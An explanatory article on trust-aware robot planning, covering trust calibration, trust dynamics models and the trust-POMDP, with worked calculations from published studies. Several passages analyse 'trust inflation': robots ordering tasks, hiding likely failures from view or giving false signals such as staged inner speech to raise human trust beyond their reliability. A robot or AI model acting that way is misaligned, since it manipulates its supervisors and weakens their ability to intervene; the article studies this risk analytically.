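# Trust-aware robot planning and the incentive to inflate human trust

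## Trust, reliance and reliability in human-robot teams

In trust-aware robot planning, a robot estimates how much a person trusts it and uses that estimate to choose its next action. The estimate matters because people who share a task with a robot can usually overrule it, and they tend to do so more often when they trust it less. Much of the research studies one person and one robot working towards a common score. Its idea of trust comes from older literature on pilots, ships' crews and plant operators.

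Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) describe a typical case in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*. A person and a robot arm clear a table of three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person can either let it continue or pick up the object instead. The robot could handle every object, but participants with no experience of it stopped it as it reached for the glass because they were afraid the glass would fall and break.

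The person's low expectation of the robot is low trust, and stopping the arm is a decision not to rely on it. The robot's reliability concerns whether the gripper would have held the glass, regardless of whether anyone was watching.

### An attitude, an act and a fact about the robot

Robotics has largely taken its definition of trust from Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, which defines it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. Robot planning research uses a narrower definition, in which trust is a person's expectation, under uncertainty, that the robot will do the task well. *Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics* (Carli and Najjar, 2021) traces a similar definition to the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who defined trust as a subjective probability that another agent will perform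 an action on which one's welfare depends.

In Lee and See's account, people base trust on how a machine works and what its designers built it for, as well as on how well it performs. Chen and colleagues set aside the first two, arguing that because human and robot share one measure of success, people will not expect the robot to deceive them and will judge it mainly on ability. That assumption is reasonable for clearing a table, but less reasonable once the robot starts choosing its actions for their effect on trust.

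Reliance is a behaviour. Lee and See place trust in the middle of a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes, then to intentions and finally to behaviour, and other factors can break the chain at each link. An operator who trusts an autopilot may still not use it because they have no time to engage it or have more trust in their own manual control. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) relied on AI more than on human experts, even though they trusted the experts more. They complained that AI was bad at mathematics but still used it at two in the morning, when no expert was available.

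Stakes also make reliance differ from trust, as the table-clearing task shows. Chen and colleagues gave the team the rewards below. The last column, calculated from those rewards, gives the chance of success above which a person who simply maximizes the expected score does better by staying put than by intervening.

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person intervenes | Staying put pays if the chance of success exceeds |
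|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | 3/4 |

Someone who thinks the robot has a 70% chance of succeeding with any object should let it take the bottles and the can and stop it from taking the glass. Their trust is the same throughout, but an observer might infer distrust after seeing only the intervention at the glass, or trust after seeing only the bottles.

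Reliability is the robot's actual probability of success on a given task. It depends on both the robot and the task, so an arm can be nearly perfect at handling bottles but very bad at handling wine glasses. Carli and Najjar use the broader term trustworthiness for the properties of a machine, such as competence, that make it fit for its purpose regardless of how people feel about it. They point out that some users distrust a robot that meets every technical standard, while others readily trust the same robot.

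### Calibrated trust, overtrust and undertrust

Trust is calibrated when it matches reliability on the task at hand. Overtrust is trust higher than reliability warrants, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust lower than reliability warrants. Overtrust typically leads to misuse, in which people depend on automation where they should not, and undertrust typically leads to disuse, in which they leave a capable machine unused. The terms misuse and disuse come from Parasuraman and Riley, who reviewed the use of automation in 1997 and named false alarms as a common cause of disuse.

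Some of the cases in Lee and See's review were disasters. Pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. The effects of disuse are less dramatic. Operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers, so the mills lost the benefit of them.

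At the table, a person who stops a fully capable robot from moving the glass gives up three points. If the robot instead dropped the glass nine times in ten, a person who did not intervene would lose 7.8 points on average, again by calculation from the published rewards. Overtrust therefore loses more points than undertrust in this example, though the reverse would be true in a task where failures lose few points and successes earn many.

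Calibration can also fail because trust is too coarse. Lee and See use "specificity" for how closely trust attaches to a particular function of a machine, or to a particular moment, and "resolution" for how finely trust separates levels of capability. A person whose trust has low specificity holds one opinion of the whole robot. If the robot is good with bottles and bad with glasses, that opinion can be too low for the bottles and too high for the glasses at the same time. Chen and colleagues list as a limitation that their model represents trust as one number for the entire system. This matters for the study of trust inflation because, when trust is this coarse, success at an easy task can raise trust on a hard one.

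### Measuring trust against reliability

Few studies have everything needed to show that trust exceeds reliability: the robot's success rate on a particular task, the person's expectation of success on that task at that time, and a common scale for comparing the two.

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Chen and colleagues use one that Bonnie Muir developed in 1990 for operators of automatic controllers. Participants rate on a seven-point scale how well they can predict the robot's behaviour from moment to moment, how much they can count on it to do its job, how much faith they have that it will cope with similar situations in future, and how much they trust it overall. The trust score is the average of the four ratings.

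Scores on this scale can show that trust rose after one event and fell after another, which is most of what a planner needs. But they cannot be subtracted from a success rate, because part of the score measures qualities other than success, such as predictability. A robot that dropped every glass would deserve the top rating for predictability, so a score of 6 does not mean that the person expects six successes in seven attempts.

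The chatbot in *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) takes the difference between a human trust score and a machine trustworthiness score, both between 0 and 1, and treats a large gap as miscalibration. The machine score started at 0.925, the underlying model's result on MMLU, a general test for language models. The human scores came from a questionnaire and started between 0.540 and 0.746. All 15 sessions therefore began in "under-trust", before participants had talked to the chatbot, even though they had reported a fairly positive intention to trust it (5.0 out of 7 on average). Ding and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch of measurements. The questionnaire did not measure how often participants expected the chatbot to succeed at the legal, financial and hiring tasks in the sessions, and MMLU did not measure how often it would.

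A top score on a trust scale doesn't reliably show overtrust either, since complete trust is accurate if the machine never fails. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza et al., 2026) surveyed 711 people about facial recognition for police and 227 about biometric payments, and proposed ranges for interpreting the scores. It treats "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of overtrust, but the participants judged hypothetical systems after a short video, so there was no record of performance to compare with their answers. One scale in *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) comes closer to what is needed, because participants estimate the percentage of the time the robot was reliable. But that estimate is an average over the whole past interaction, so it may not match the robot's reliability on the next object, which may be harder.

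Trust can also be measured through behaviour. The intervention rate is the share of the robot's attempts that the person stops, and a robot can record it during the task without questioning anyone. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, favour measures of this general kind, including how closely a person's movements synchronize with the robot's, partly because people interpret the words in questionnaires differently. But as the reward table shows, the intervention rate depends on stakes as well as trust, so a low rate may mean that people trust the robot or that they have little to lose. The evidence linking trust ratings to intervention is also less secure than its age suggests. One of the early studies, by Muir and Moray in 1996, used a simulated pasteurizing plant, and FORRT's atlas of replications lists a 2021 attempt to repeat it as a failure,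 with data patterns inconsistent with the original.

A better test varies the machine's reliability and checks whether people's reliance changes with it. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes this design as typical and attributes it to the traditional view that trust is warranted when the machine's trustworthiness *causes* it. Someone might trust a robot to the right degree because they like its voice, but their trust would not change if the robot got worse.

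### Planning when part of the state is hidden

To act on human trust, a robot must plan around something it cannot observe directly. The starting point is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy assigns an action to every state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting slightly less.

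The planner observes the full state in an MDP, but in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) part of the state is hidden, and the planner receives only observations that depend on the state. It therefore keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and its policy assigns an action to each belief.

*Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) illustrates this with a standard puzzle. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. Finding the treasure gives a reward of 10, and finding the tiger gives a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. By calculation from these figures, opening either door at the initial 50-50 belief has an expected reward of −45. After one growl from the left, the probability that the tiger is on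 the left is 0.85, and opening the right-hand door still has an expected reward of −6.5. A second growl from the left raises the probability to about 0.97 and the expected reward to about +6.7. Listening is worthwhile only because it improves the later choice of door.

The general rule for updating a belief *b* after action *a* and observation *o* is

*b*′(*s*′) ∝ P(*o* | *s*′, *a*) × Σₛ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*)

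The sum predicts the new hidden state, the first factor gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and rescaling then makes the probabilities add up to one.

In the table-clearing task, the objects still on the table are the visible part of the state, the person's trust is the hidden part, and the observation is whether the person intervenes. If the person intervenes when the robot goes for the glass, low trust becomes more probable. Not intervening for a bottle is only weak evidence about trust, because even a wary person loses nothing if a sealed bottle falls. The robot's policy chooses the next object based on what is left on the table and its current belief about the person's trust.

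Unlike listening in the tiger puzzle, which does not move the tiger, almost everything a robot does in front of a person can change that person's trust. The prediction step in the formula has to include this effect, and the planner can then search for actions that push trust in whichever direction leads to more reward.

### Three ways of raising trust

A robot can raise a person's trust by succeeding at the task that matters while the person watches. Trust goes up because the robot is reliable. If its reliability later falls, the person sees it fail and trusts it less.

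A robot can also choose which performance the person sees. Chen and colleagues' planner takes the bottles first and leaves the glass until trust has grown. The performance is real, and their robot could carry the glass, so this order made wary people's trust more accurate. But a robot that was good with bottles and dropped most glasses could start the same way, and the person would have seen nothing to tell the two robots apart. Selection can also keep failures out of view. When the same researchers simulated a robot that usually drops the glass and set it to maximize trust, it reached for the glass at the start, partly because people were most likely to step in then and so never see it fail.

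The remaining way is to send false signals, which raise trust without reflecting the robot's performance. Carli and Najjar discuss robots with "inner speech", which people find more competent and trustworthy because they appear to talk themselves through a problem. The speech may help a person judge the robot if it reports what the robot is actually computing, but if the robot would sound just as thoughtful whatever its success rate, the trust it gains is unrelated to its reliability.

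Whether this is a fault depends on the target level of trust. Webb and Hunt argue that a robot team should keep trust high enough for the mission, which can mean building trust, lowering it when the robots are poorly suited to the task, or giving people more control so that the mission requires less trust. Trust inflation is robot behaviour that raises trust above the level that the robot's reliability warrants. A planner that aims for the trust a mission requires can cause it, because the mission may require more trust than the robot's reliability warrants.

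The planners considered here maximize the team payoff, a single reward that human and robot share. A broken glass loses the team nine points, whether the human or the robot was too confident. Unlike a robot built to sell something, these planners have no separate goal that inflated trust would serve. The question is when maximizing the shared payoff would still favour more trust than the robot has earned.

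## How robots estimate trust and predict its changes

A planner that takes trust into account needs an estimate of how much the person trusts the robot now and a forecast of how each possible action would change that trust. Researchers usually get both from a trust dynamics model, a rule for how trust changes after each success, failure or intervention. The planner applies the rule to past events to get the estimate and to possible future events to get the forecast. An error in the rule therefore distorts both the robot's estimate of the person's trust and its calculation of the value of gaining more.

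### What goes in and what comes out

The easiest inputs to collect are the robot's own record of successes and failures and its log of interventions. Ratings measure trust more directly, but they interrupt the task, so designers tend to collect them during a training period and only occasionally afterwards. The estimate is either a single number, usually between 0 (no trust) and 1 (complete trust), or a probability for each possible level of trust. A POMDP planner needs the probabilities because they form its belief about the hidden state.

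*Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) compared some of these inputs. Twenty-one people supervised a simulated drone as it followed coastlines, roads and forest paths, and they could take over the steering with a gamepad. The trust they reported after each session was strongly related to the share of time they spent intervening, but only weakly related to the drone's record of its own failures (p = 0.08). One likely reason for the weak relation is that the record counted only moments when the drone's software produced no steering command, so a drone that steadily followed the wrong edge would have logged no failure.

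Some estimators instead use signals from the body, such as brain activity, skin conductance and eye movements, but the sensors can be intrusive or noisy. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) trained a model on people's body language and the robot's motion, using the people's stated preferences between robot movements as labels. A robot could use such a model to adjust its speed or its distance from a person without asking for ratings. But the model predicts which movement a person trusts more, which can't show whether their trust exceeds the robot's reliability.

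### Time-series models and OPTIMo

John Lee and Neville Moray built an early trust dynamics model in 1992 from experiments with a simulated pasteurization plant, whose operators chose between automatic and manual control. In outline, it predicts trust *T* at trial *t* from the previous level of trust, the plant's performance *P* and the occurrence of faults *F*:

*T*ₜ = φ*T*ₜ₋₁ + *a*₀*P*ₜ + *a*₁*P*ₜ₋₁ + *b*₀*F*ₜ + *b*₁*F*ₜ₋₁

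The coefficients come from fitting the equation to operators' ratings. Because each level of trust depends on the one before, a fault continues to lower trust after the plant has recovered. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a University of Illinois thesis that used a similar plant, likewise found that the effects of faults spread over several trials. It also found that operators' choice of manual or automatic control corresponded to their trust combined with their confidence in their own skill, so a person who takes over may be confident of doing the job well rather than distrustful of the automation.

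Fitting a model of this type requires frequent ratings, and the model does not use interventions. Xu and Gregory Dudek addressed both problems with OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, which is a dynamic Bayesian network. It represents trust as a chain of hidden levels, one for each short time window, with probabilistic links from each level to the next and to whatever the robot observes in that window. Xu used three-second windows for real-time estimates.

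In each window OPTIMo first predicts and then corrects, as in the POMDP belief update. The prediction centres on

*t*ₖ = *t*ₖ₋₁ + *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*ₖ + *w*₂(*x*ₖ − *x*ₖ₋₁)

where *t* is trust, *x* is the robot's performance from 0 to 1, and the weights are personal to each user. Random variation around this value spreads the belief out. The correction then uses the person's behaviour. OPTIMo gives an intervention a higher probability when trust is low, when trust has just dropped, or when the person has an outside reason to take over, such as steering the drone to a new target. If the person intervenes without such a reason, high levels of trust become less probable. Ratings narrow the belief in a similar way, and so do button presses reporting that trust has risen or fallen, with an allowance for wrong presses because participants said they made them.

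For one participant, the fitted weights predicted that trust would rise by 0.0064 in each window of good performance, drop by 0.0118 when the drone first failed, and drop by a further 0.0089 in each window until it recovered. These weights imply that trust rises on average if the drone performs well in more than about 58% of windows. Trust would therefore drift towards its maximum for a drone that worked 70% of the time, and towards zero for one that worked half the time. Real interventions would correct the robot's estimate as they occurred, but a planner predicting future trust must rely on the fitted model alone, and would forecast near-total trust in a mediocre robot.

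The three-second version of OPTIMo predicted participants' ratings with a typical error of 0.16 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.32 for a personalized version of Lee and Moray's model that used only information available during the task. A version that updated once per session had an error of 0.12. These results come from five test ratings per person, and OPTIMo's predictions correlated significantly with the ratings for only a third of participants. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) later provided some support for inferring trust from behaviour, as the trust levels that a hidden Markov model estimated from people's actions corresponded to their own reports.

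Other linear models distinguish more kinds of event. Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, had 11 people supervise a simulated robot collecting groceries while they also tracked a moving ball with a mouse. After each trial, participants rated their trust on an 11-point scale. The fitted rule keeps 92% of the previous trust and adds an amount that depends on what happened:

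| Event | Easy object | Hard object |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | +0.76 | +0.78 |
| Robot fails | −0.38 | −0.43 |
| Robot asks for help | +0.26 | +0.52 |
| Person interrupts | −0.12 | −0.12 |

Trust also falls by 8% in every trial, so the net change differs from these amounts. For a person whose trust starts at 7, the calculated level is 7.20 after seeing a success with an easy object and 6.01 after seeing a failure with a hard one. Asking for help with a hard object raises trust from 4 to 4.20 but lowers it slightly from 7 to 6.96.

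Mangalindan and Srivastava also fitted a formula for the probability that the person lets the robot continue, based on trust, the difficulty of the object and engagement in the ball task. With engagement at 8 out of 10, the formula gives a 75% chance that the person lets the robot continue with a hard object when trust is 3, and a 91% chance when trust is 9. For easy objects the chance is about 99% at both trust levels, so, as with the bottles in the table-clearing task, the robot learns almost nothing about trust when the person lets it continue.

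### The Beta model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a model that needs only four numbers per person. It describes trust with a Beta distribution, a probability curve over the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers. One of them, *a*, represents the good experience a person has accumulated with the robot, and the other, *b*, represents the bad. Predicted trust is the mean of the distribution:

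trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

After each task, both numbers are open to change. In the form given by Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, the update is

*a* → *a* + *w*ₛ*x*
*b* → *b* + *w*_f(1 − *x*)

where *x* is the robot's performance on the task. A complete success (*x* = 1) adds *w*ₛ to *a*, a complete failure (*x* = 0) adds *w*_f to *b*, and a partial success adds something to each. The four personal numbers are the two weights and the starting values of *a* and *b*.

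Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) ran simulations in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* with *w*ₛ = 10 and *w*_f = 20, starting from either (100, 50) or (50, 100). The table below, calculated from the update rule, shows the effect of one failure and the recovery from it.

| | Starting at (100, 50) | Trust | Starting at (50, 100) | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (100, 50) | 0.67 | (50, 100) | 0.33 |
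| After one failure | (100, 70) | 0.59 | (50, 120) | 0.29 |
| After one success | (110, 70) | 0.61 | (60, 120) | 0.33 |
| After two successes | (120, 70) | 0.63 | | |
| After three successes | (130, 70) | 0.65 | | |
| After four successes | (140, 70) | 0.67 | | |

The trusting person needs four successes to return to their earlier level of trust, and the wary person needs one. In general, restoring trust after a failure takes (*w*_f/*w*ₛ) × (*a*/*b*) successes, so with these weights a person whose trust was 0.9 before the failure would need 18. High trust is therefore hard to maintain in this model unless the robot rarely fails.

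The model encodes three regularities from earlier experiments, which the 2023 paper calls continuity, negativity bias and stabilization. Continuity means that current trust depends on trust a moment earlier, so the model carries *a* and *b* forward. Negativity bias means that failures usually change trust more than successes do. Setting *w*_f above *w*ₛ produces this bias for the trusting person, whose trust falls by 0.078 after a failure and rises by 0.021 after a success. With the same weights, the bias reverses slightly at (50, 100), where a success raises trust by 0.042 and a failure lowers it by 0.039.

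Stabilization means that trust settles down with experience, because each new event changes the ratio of *a* to *b* less as they grow. In Guo and Yang's model, a long good record can therefore keep trust high well after a deteriorating robot has stopped deserving it. Three failures in a row take trust from 0.67 to below 0.5 when the person starts at (*a*, *b*) = (100, 50), but it takes 26 when they start at (1000, 500). Guo and Yang assume that the robot's ability stays constant and list this as a limitation.

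### Where trust settles

Suppose that a robot succeeds with a fixed probability *p*. After a large number *n* of tasks it will have succeeded about *pn* times and failed about (1 − *p*)*n* times. The starting values of *a* and *b* become negligible beside the accumulated experience, and *n* cancels, so trust approaches

*p* *w*ₛ / (*p* *w*ₛ + (1 − *p*) *w*_f)

Equivalently, the long-run odds of trust equal the odds of success multiplied by *w*ₛ/*w*_f. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of success of 4 to 1. If failures weigh twice as much as successes, the odds of trust are 2 to 1, and trust settles at 0.67. The table gives values for other robots, calculated the same way.

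| Reliability | Failures weigh double (10, 20) | Equal weights | Successes weigh double (20, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Unless a robot always succeeds or always fails, a person's trust in it becomes calibrated only if they give its successes and failures equal weight. A person who gives failures double weight ends up trusting the robot too little, even after watching every attempt, and more experience with the same robot will not correct this. A planner that raised this person's trust above its natural level could be making it more accurate. If the person instead gives successes double weight, they end up trusting the robot too much without any encouragement from it, and the same planner would add to their overtrust.

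As with Muir's questionnaire, a trust score of 0.67 does not necessarily mean an expected success rate of 67%. After each trial, participants rated the machine's reliability and their trust in it separately, and Guo and Yang fitted the model to the trust ratings. The weights of 10 and 20 in the 2021 paper are also illustrative. They were chosen to reflect the general finding that failures affect trust more than successes do, but the two-to-one ratio has no direct support.

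Factors other than task outcomes may also influence where trust settles. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, simulated teams in which a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it, but which also have ways to repair trust. The scenario with an unreliable robot ended with the highest trust (73.2), despite a task success rate of only 33.4%. The simulation involved no new human participants, so it shows what such rules can produce but not whether people behave this way. *TIP* (2023) extends the Beta model to trust that people acquire from teammates' reports of their own trust, which it assumes are truthful.

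### Fitting the model to different people

Guo and Yang tested their model on data from 39 people who each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones. The drones detected threats with a reliability of 70%, 80% or 90%. For each person, the researchers used data from the other 38 to work out which weights and starting values were plausible. They then adjusted these to fit that person's own trust ratings, using one rating after each of the first ten trials and one every ten trials after that.

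The Beta rule's typical error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for OPTIMo. However, to test all three on the same data, Guo and Yang modified the other two to use only the robot's performance, so OPTIMo ran without data on interventions, its most informative input in Xu's study. The comparison supports the Beta rule as a description of how outcomes change trust, but it doesn't show which estimator would work best on a robot that people can interrupt.

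More frequent ratings also improved accuracy. The error was 0.059 with a rating every second trial and 0.085 with one every 25 trials. Lengthening the initial training period from 5 trials to 40 helped less, reducing the error from 0.076 to 0.068.

Some participants did not fit the model. Guo and Yang sorted people into three groups: Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers. The Bayesian decision makers followed the three regularities. Oscillators' trust swung widely throughout, and disbelievers reported low trust whatever the drones did. Four participants almost always gave very low ratings. A planner that spent several tasks trying to raise a disbeliever's trust would lose time or points for nothing, and one that treated an oscillator's temporarily high trust as lasting could attempt a risky task at the wrong moment.

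*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) found a different division among 51 people supervising an autonomous robot. Its switched-linear model applies different linear rules under different conditions, and updates the trust estimate when the robot sends a status report or the supervisor intervenes. The trust dynamics were "ambivalent" with respect to performance for 59.2% of participants, "pessimistic" for 32.6% and "optimistic" for 8.2%. If the optimists gain more trust from good performance than they lose from bad, they fit the case in the right-hand column of the long-run table, and would come to overtrust an imperfect robot without any encouragement. The study also produced models for clusters of similar people and for the whole population, which a robot can use to make predictions about a new person.

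Every model here has difficulty estimating a new user's trust. Participants in Xu's study said they could not confidently rate a robot they had not yet used, so OPTIMo starts by treating all levels of trust as equally likely. A user's background gives some indication of their initial trust. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018) found that people with more experience of robots began with higher trust, although the association was only moderately significant.

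### Trust in one task and trust in another

All the models so far represent trust in a robot as a single quantity. Chen and colleagues do the same in their planner, which uses a linear rule with random variation much like OPTIMo's. Soh and colleagues studied how trust varies between tasks, which a single quantity can't capture. They showed 32 people a real robot doing household tasks, either picking up objects or moving around a room, and a simulated car parking or driving in traffic. Each participant watched two tasks of the same kind and difficulty, which either both succeeded or both failed. Before and after watching, participants rated how much they trusted the robot to perform three other tasks, using a seven-point scale.

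Trust carried over mainly to similar tasks. After the household demonstrations, participants' trust in a task of the same kind differed from their trust in the observed task by 0.28 points on average, compared with 1.78 points for a task of the other kind. Some trust or distrust still carried over between kinds. People who saw the car succeed extended their trust more readily to easier manoeuvres (a difference of 1.25 points) than to harder ones (2.43 points). After failures, distrust seemed to spread more easily to harder tasks, but that result was not statistically significant.

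Muir's general trust questionnaire was also a poor guide to how much people trusted the robot on unfamiliar tasks. Its scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust on tasks of the same kind and difficulty as the demonstration, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust on tasks of a different kind.

To represent this, Soh and colleagues replaced the single number with a function that gives a level of trust for every task. One version uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method for learning an unknown function from a few observations. The model places similar tasks close together in an abstract space, and the similarity of two tasks at distance *d* is exp(−*d*²). When the robot succeeds at one task, predicted trust rises for that task and, to a lesser extent, for its neighbours. Distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot by itself explain why trust spreads more easily to easy tasks. The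 researchers therefore added imaginary past successes and failures, fitted to the data, to represent what people expect before they see the robot do anything.

A hybrid of this model and a neural network predicted trust in tasks outside its training data with an average error of 0.156 for the household robot and 0.163 for the car, compared with 0.195 and 0.222 for a single-number model similar to OPTIMo. The task space came from the wording of task descriptions, which sometimes led to poor predictions. After a robot had avoided obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon, the model predicted a reasonable trust of 0.61 for picking up a banana, but an implausible 0.83 for "navigate to the moon".

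The driving results suggest that, in the table-clearing task, people who see the robot succeed with a bottle would extend only part of their new trust to the wine glass, because the glass is harder. A planner that models trust as a single number could therefore overestimate how much a run of easy successes will reduce people's interventions at the glass. Some trust probably carries over because both tasks involve picking things up. How much is uncertain, since each participant saw only two demonstrations and had nothing to lose if the robot failed. Participants also saw each demonstration in full, and Soh and colleagues leave open how trust develops when people miss some of a robot's successes or failures.

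## The trust-POMDP: planning with trust as a hidden state

A trust-POMDP is a POMDP in which the hidden part of the state is a person's trust. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues introduced it in *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), using the table-clearing task and a robot that never failed. They later collected more data and added failures to the model in a longer version (preprint 2018, journal 2020). The planner combines a trust dynamics model with a trust-behaviour model, a rule for how the person's actions depend on trust. It can then calculate how moving a bottle now will affect what the person does several steps later, when the robot reaches for the glass.

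### Trust in place of the whole history

The starting point is an ordinary MDP in which two parties act. The world state *x* records which objects are still on the table. At each step the robot chooses an action *a*ᴿ, the person sees it and responds with an action *a*ᴴ (staying put or intervening), and the team receives a reward *r*. The robot looks for the policy with the highest expected total

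E[ Σₜ 0.99ᵗ *r*(*x*ₜ, *a*ᴿₜ, *a*ᴴₜ) ]

The discount factor of 0.99 hardly matters over five objects, since leaving the glass until last reduces the value of its three points by only about 4%.

To calculate this total, the robot has to predict the person's responses, which could depend on everything that has happened so far. The history *h* grows with every step, and planning over all possible histories quickly becomes impractical. Chen and colleagues therefore use trust, written *θ*, as a compact stand-in for the history:

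P(*a*ᴴ | *x*, *a*ᴿ, *θ*) ≈ P(*a*ᴴ | *x*, *a*ᴿ, *h*)

The planner's state is then the pair (*x*, *θ*), where *x* is visible and *θ* is a hidden trust level from 1 to 7, the range of Muir's questionnaire. This relies on the strong assumption that two people with the same trust will respond in the same way, even if one has just seen the robot drop the can and the other has seen only successes.

Trust changes according to the outcome *e* of each attempt. There are nine possible outcomes, because the robot may succeed, fail or meet with an intervention on each of three kinds of object. The new level of trust follows a normal distribution:

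*θ*′ ~ N(*α*ₑ*θ* + *β*ₑ, *σ*ₑ²)

Here *α*ₑ is the share of the old trust that carries over, *β*ₑ is a fixed amount added or subtracted, and *σ*ₑ measures how unpredictable the change is. All three depend on the outcome, so breaking a glass can lower trust more than dropping a bottle. In the fitted model, success raised trust and failure lowered it, while an intervention left it the same or slightly lower. People with high trust lost more after a failure, and people with low trust gained more after a success.

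### From trust to intervention

The trust-behaviour model has two steps. It first converts trust into the person's expected probability *b* that the robot will succeed with object *j*:

*b* = S(*γ*ⱼ*θ* + *η*ⱼ), where S(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function S turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Each kind of object has its own *γ* and *η*, so the same level of trust can produce a high expectation for bottles and a low one for the glass. The second step converts that expectation into behaviour:

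P(stay put) = S(*b r*ˢ + (1 − *b*) *r*ᶠ)

where *r*ˢ is the reward if the robot succeeds and *r*ᶠ is the reward if it fails. The expression in brackets is the score the person expects from staying put. Since an intervention scores zero, the person is more likely than not to stay put when that expected score is positive. The table gives the published rewards, with probabilities calculated from the formula.

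| Object | Success | Failure | Intervention | Stays put if *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 0.75 | *b* = 0.9 | *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 62% | 68% | 71% | 73% |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 0 | 27% | 62% | 80% | 88% |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | 5% | 50% | 86% | 95% |

Raising *b* from 0.75 to 0.9 adds 36 percentage points to the chance that the person lets the robot take the glass, but only 3 points for a bottle. Extra trust therefore matters far more for the glass, which gives the planner a reason to gain it beforehand. A weakness of the formula is that it has no setting for how consistently people choose the better option, so it predicts nearly random choices when the stakes are small. In the bottle row, it predicts that even someone certain that the robot will succeed stops it 27% of the time.

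To fit both models, Chen and colleagues recruited 231 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and used data from 222 of them. Participants watched a video of the robot reaching for an object, chose whether to intervene, watched the result and then rated their trust. The robot always succeeded in one round of data collection and often failed in another. In half of the trials it took the objects in a random order, and in the other half it used one of a few preset orders, such as glass first or glass last.

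The researchers also fitted a version without trust, in which *b* is a constant for each object. They compared the two versions by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the choices people made. Values closer to zero are better. The version with trust scored −153.37 and the version without it −156.40, a small gain given that the trust version has two adjustable parameters for each object instead of one. The Akaike information criterion, a common way of comparing models, deducts one unit of log-likelihood for each extra parameter, which would leave an advantage of only 0.03.

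The scores may not cover all of the data either. Calculated from the formula, the score for three bottle decisions from each of 222 people could be no better than about −209 in natural logarithms, even before adding the can and the glass. The figures would fit the conference paper's 76 usable participants much better. Chen and colleagues attribute both models' low scores to large differences between people. Interventions became less frequent as trust rose, most clearly for the glass when trust was at its maximum, but this comparison alone gives only weak support for planning with trust.

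### Updating the belief and finding a policy

The robot updates its belief about trust, B(*θ*), in the usual way for a POMDP, except that it first corrects for the person's response and then predicts how the outcome will change trust:

B′(*θ*′) ∝ Σ_*θ* P(*θ*′ | *θ*, *e*) P(*a*ᴴ | *x*, *a*ᴿ, *θ*) B(*θ*)

The robot can learn much more about a person's trust from some objects than from others. Suppose the robot considers two kinds of person equally likely, one who expects it to succeed 60% of the time with any object and one who expects 90%. If the person stays put, the calculated probability that they are the more trusting kind rises from 50% to 52% for a bottle, 67% for the can and 86% for the glass.

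Chen and colleagues solve for the policy with SARSOP, an algorithm that saves computation by focusing on the beliefs a good policy is likely to reach. It runs before the task starts, so during the task the robot only updates its belief and looks up the next action. A task with n objects has 4^n states, or 1,024 for five objects, and SARSOP can handle roughly nine objects. Larger tasks need planners that search ahead only from the current belief. One of these, DESPOT, has driven a vehicle through a crowd while replanning three times a second.

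### Trials with a robot that never failed

Chen and colleagues tested the planner against a "myopic" robot, which used the version of the model without trust and took the objects in order of reward (glass, can, then bottles). The trust-POMDP robot typically took the three bottles first, then the can, then the glass. Neither robot had access to the participants' trust ratings. The online trial had 201 usable participants, who responded to videos. The laboratory trial had 20, who could press a button to stop a real robot arm and then pick up the object themselves.

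| | Online (101 trust-POMDP, 100 myopic) | Real robot (10 and 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in team payoff | F(1, 199) = 7.81, p = 0.006 | F(1, 18) = 11.22, p = 0.004 |
| Effect size (Cohen's *d*) | 0.4 | 1.5 |
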